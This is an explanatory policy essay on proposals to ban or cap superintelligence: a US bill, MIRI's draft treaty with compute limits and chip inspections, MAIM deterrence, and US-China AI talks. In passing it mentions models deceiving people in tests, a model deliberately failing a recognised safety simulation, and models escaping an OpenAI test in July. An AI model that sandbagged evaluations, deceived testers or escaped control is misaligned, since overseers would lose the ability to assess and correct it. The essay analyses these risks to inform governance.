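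Under the later wording, whether a model is illegal depends on which humans the department compares it with. Suppose the department lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats a typical adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 30. The first comparison would make the model illegal, and the second would leave it on sale. Today's leading models know far more law, medicine and programming than a typical adult, so the first comparison would quite likely ban them. The result also depends on which tasks the department chooses. A model would score much higher if the list included every programming language separately than if it included programming once and used the other places for tasks such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a colleague is ill.

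The summary's phrase about easy modification would make the result even less stable, because developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. A model that was legal in March could become illegal in June because somebody found a better way to use it.

Resistbot's public petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats Yampolskiy's reply to complaints about vagueness. He argues that laws often regulate categories that experts have to interpret, and that by the time we can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good defence of the approval process, because a company that was unsure could ask the department before training a model, but it is a weaker defence of the prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and an engineer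 should not have to guess which 100 tasks a prosecutor will choose. Congress could solve much of this problem by punishing people only for building without approval, which is far easier to prove than superintelligence.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because existing models have deceived people in tests, and agents routinely rewrite the instructions and tools they work with. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits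 that the bill would ban. The list is sensible as a set of things to monitor, but if it works as a ban, that objection is right, and Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems would be worth much less.

### Whether an uploaded person would be illegal

The sponsors' summary does not mention uploads, so how the ban would apply to Ruth, the uploaded music teacher, is open to interpretation. She would first have to count as artificial intelligence. The definition in existing federal law covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans. Ruth chooses her own objectives, but she also gives piano lessons to customers who tell her what they want to learn, so a court could decide either way.

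If she did count, the summary would cover her, because a faithful copy of a human mind matches human performance. The bill itself would probably not cover her at normal speed, since she would be no better than other people at most things. At 1,000 times normal speed, she could finish most mental work long before anyone else, and a prosecutor might argue that this exceeds human performance.

The pause fits Ruth even less well, because it depends on the number of operations used to train a system, and the company scanned her instead of training her. If an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, running her would use 10²⁵ in about four months, but operations used to run a system don't count as training.

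A mistake here would be serious because the department would have the job of destroying superintelligences. If Ruth is a person, that would mean killing her for being as capable as she was before. A complete exemption for uploads would be dangerous too, since it would protect a ruler's army of fast, loyal copies. Human uploading is probably decades away, so Congress has plenty of time to write separate rules for it.

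### Testing for the power to disempower humanity

A system would also be illegal if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is closer to what people fear than a count of tasks, and it would not cover a highly capable system that could not do much harm. The September summary added "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. That would include a system able to stage a coup for its owner, though "undermining" is broad enough to cover a program that writes effective propaganda.

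Nobody can test this ability directly, because a successful test would be an AI takeover. Testers would have to measure the skills involved separately, such as an AI's ability to break into computers, acquire money, persuade people to help, and copy itself to other machines. For decades after 1992, American scientists checked nuclear weapons in a similar way, by testing components and running simulations, but they could compare their results with more than 1,000 earlier explosions. AI testers have no comparable record to show which combination of skills is enough for a takeover.

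A clean result would also prove little. If a model would succeed in one attempt out of 100, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it would fail in all of 100 independent simulations, and testers might well approve it. A model that recognised the simulation could fail on purpose. More realistic tests would give better evidence, but they would give the model more real tools, and the July incident began in a test.

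The result also depends on the world outside the laboratory. A system that could not overpower anybody today might be able to after an army bought robots that the system could hack. The department would therefore have to retest old models as their surroundings changed, and might have to ban one that millions of people were using. It would do better to limit individual skills, which testers can measure with less danger, and to be strictest about the skills that let a system avoid correction.

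### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Semafor's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that progressives in Congress see a ban as a top priority, including for possible presidential candidates.

Fortune reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only in a personal capacity, thinks the current path will most probably end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support is notable because a ban would threaten their employers' plans, but it doesn't show what most of their colleagues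 think.

Politicians' views on the issue do not closely follow party lines. In September, Sanders appeared at an AI conference that Bannon also attended, and both men oppose data centres. Other politicians prefer milder measures. Common Dreams reports that on the day of Sanders's announcement, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

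Trump is the largest obstacle to the act. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was not necessarily promising to build what Sanders wants to ban, but the remark suggests he is unlikely to support a pause. He also disagrees with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have called for more government oversight.

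Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition in favour of the bill, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

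They would also have to answer the objection that the United States should not have to pause unless other countries do, which Casar says he has heard from people in the technology industry, among others. Casar replies that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address the possibility that a Chinese laboratory would carry on.

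## An international agreement to stop superintelligence

A ban in one country would leave every other country free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

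Sanders and Casar's bill directs the US government to seek international agreements. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have written a complete draft of one, with fifteen articles. The treaty would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The researchers admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

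MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the draft, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because no government accepts anything close to that risk from nuclear power.

### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The US bill contains a similar test, which nobody can run safely. The draft avoids the need to run such a test by presuming that any unauthorised training above its compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

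| Training compute | Rule | A model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | AlphaFold |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | |

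The cap is a tenth of the level at which the US bill's pause begins and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running these models but could hardly improve them, since the permitted further training is about half a percent of the compute used to train GPT-4. The treaty would in effect freeze AI at the level it had reached when the treaty came into force, so every year of delay would leave more powerful systems in use.

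### Registering and monitoring chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy them.

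Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company run an existing model but not train a new one. Inspectors could also measure the power supply, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

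### Restrictions on research

The treaty would also restrict research into improving general training methods, spreading training across many small sites, and making faster AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in former AI companies. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this monitoring practical.

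Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Their main precedent is an American law of 1946 that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Under the draft agreement, a graduate student could break the law by finding a cheaper way to train a model.

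The restrictions could eventually extend to mind uploading. The draft's notes list connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, among the fields the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. An uploaded person who needed a thousand chips would have to live at a declared site, where inspectors could prevent some of the abuses a private operator could commit. But the inspectors could also turn her off if they couldn't work out what her chips were doing.

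### Inspection, enforcement and the two founding powers

If a country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

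The council would also need unanimity to declare a violation, so it could never condemn either of its founding members. If one of them broke the agreement, the draft relies on spying, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and force. A member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could act without the council's permission. It should try sanctions first, but could then launch cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

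These rules would reduce the danger of losing control to AI by concentrating control over computing in two governments. The council could amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only make suggestions. Scher and colleagues reply that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, but it doesn't justify giving the other 190 or so countries so little say. A larger council that decided by majority vote would be fairer and could order inspections in America and China, although both would probably refuse to join on those terms.

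### How inspectors would find hidden chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see the substations and transmission lines they need and the heat they give off. For smaller sites, investigators would rely on sales records, informants and interviews with people such as the technicians who install cooling systems. The power figures below are for the chips alone, at 700 watts each.

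| H100s at a secret site | Power | Time to reach the 10²⁴ cap | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very difficult |

A thousand hidden chips could therefore break the cap in under two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing. Sales records wouldn't always reveal them, since the draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But breaking the cap falls far short of building a superintelligence. The same thousand chips would need almost eight months to match GPT-4's training and about 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷, so with today's methods an agreement could still work if inspectors missed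 small sites.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

That would change as better methods weakened this cap, just as they would weaken Aguirre's. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow models as capable as ones that originally took eight times as much compute. Scher and colleagues think the compute needed has been falling faster, to a third each year, which makes the factor 27. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted compute in January 2025, could have been trained within the cap by spring 2026.

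To keep pace for three years by lowering its limits, the coalition would have to cut the number of H100 chips allowed without monitoring from 16 to about 0.6, which would bring ordinary people's computers under inspection. Scher and colleagues consider this both wrong and impractical, so they want to stop the research itself. They worry more about sudden advances than about the average trend, because one 2017 invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold.

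AI progress since the draft came out has exposed a more serious gap in its inspections. Inspectors would concentrate on training, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Now that Claude leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research, a declared data centre running only existing models could be doing forbidden research. To distinguish that research from ordinary programming, inspectors would have to read what the models wrote, including customers' private work. Scher and colleagues foresaw that AI capable of such research would require more invasive controls, but their draft doesn't set them out.

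### If a country refuses

The treaty can't take effect without both the United States and China. Under the draft, if a country with few chips refused to join, members could fairly easily stop supplying it, because so few companies make the chips and the machines used to make them. A refusal by Russia, for example, would be much harder to deal with, even though Russia is not a leader in AI, because bombing a data centre there could start a nuclear war.

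Force may also only delay what it is meant to stop. The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. More than a year later, after another war, Trump and Xi were still calling on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

### Comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

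The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so the agreement they propose would need a better record.

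Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did fifty years ago.

Research on algorithms is more like research on biological weapons, which a small team can do in a laboratory that looks like any other. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The draft's ban on research would therefore be much harder to verify than its controls on chips, which are fairly credible, at least for large sites.

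### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain superintelligence without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

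Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American project is close to superintelligence. The system would endanger China whether it obeyed its makers or escaped them, so China would have a strong reason to ruin the project by hacking the data centre or, if that failed, bombing it. American leaders, expecting this, would not start such a project, and China would hold back for the same reason. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

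MAIM doesn't require either side to trust the other or to let in inspectors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to war. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it for good.

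Each side would also have to know when the other had gone too far. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but an intelligence explosion might look like ordinary heavy use of a data centre. METR found much of the evidence at Anthropic ambiguous even with the company's cooperation, and spies would have less information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government reviews its rival four times a year and has a 1 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that superintelligence is imminent. The chance of at least one false alarm between them in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent.

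Like MAIM, MIRI's draft would depend on threats if the United States or China cheated. But its inspections and fixed limits would give both governments much better information before they decided whether to attack, which is a strong reason to prefer it. MAIM is more realistic only in that it doesn't require a signed agreement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their September summit in Washington, they formally set up the talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because it uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls them the AI Dialogue.

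The channel could be useful. If the models that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

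On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is broader, since it would cover shooting down a single drone, which is hardly a major action. Neither promise limits how capable AI may become. Bessent also says that American companies must keep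 their lead, which MIRI's team admits its treaty would give up. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Scher and colleagues outline six stages toward safe superintelligence. The second stage, which the United States and China have begun, includes secure communication channels. Negotiations on a training cap begin in the third.

### Calls at the United Nations and campaigns for a treaty

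*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week at the UN General Assembly in September when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. That week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Trump, who opposed any international scheme, gathered company leaders that month to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

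Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. AI Safety Connect and other civil society groups issued a statement on recursive self-improvement on the same day, 24 September. A halt would interrupt the feedback loop directly, while a compute cap does so only in part. But governments would have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement.

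Other campaigners want to forbid superintelligence itself. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also campaigned for a treaty. The idea of a worldwide cap is older than MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

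At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres went further and asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He did not propose a cap, though such a framework could one day include one. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will be in office at the deadline.

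The Barbados summit also showed what poorer countries might want in return for accepting limits. Participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and the prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. MIRI's draft would let these countries use such chips under inspection, much as the nuclear treaty offers its members peaceful nuclear technology. However, it would not let them train AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
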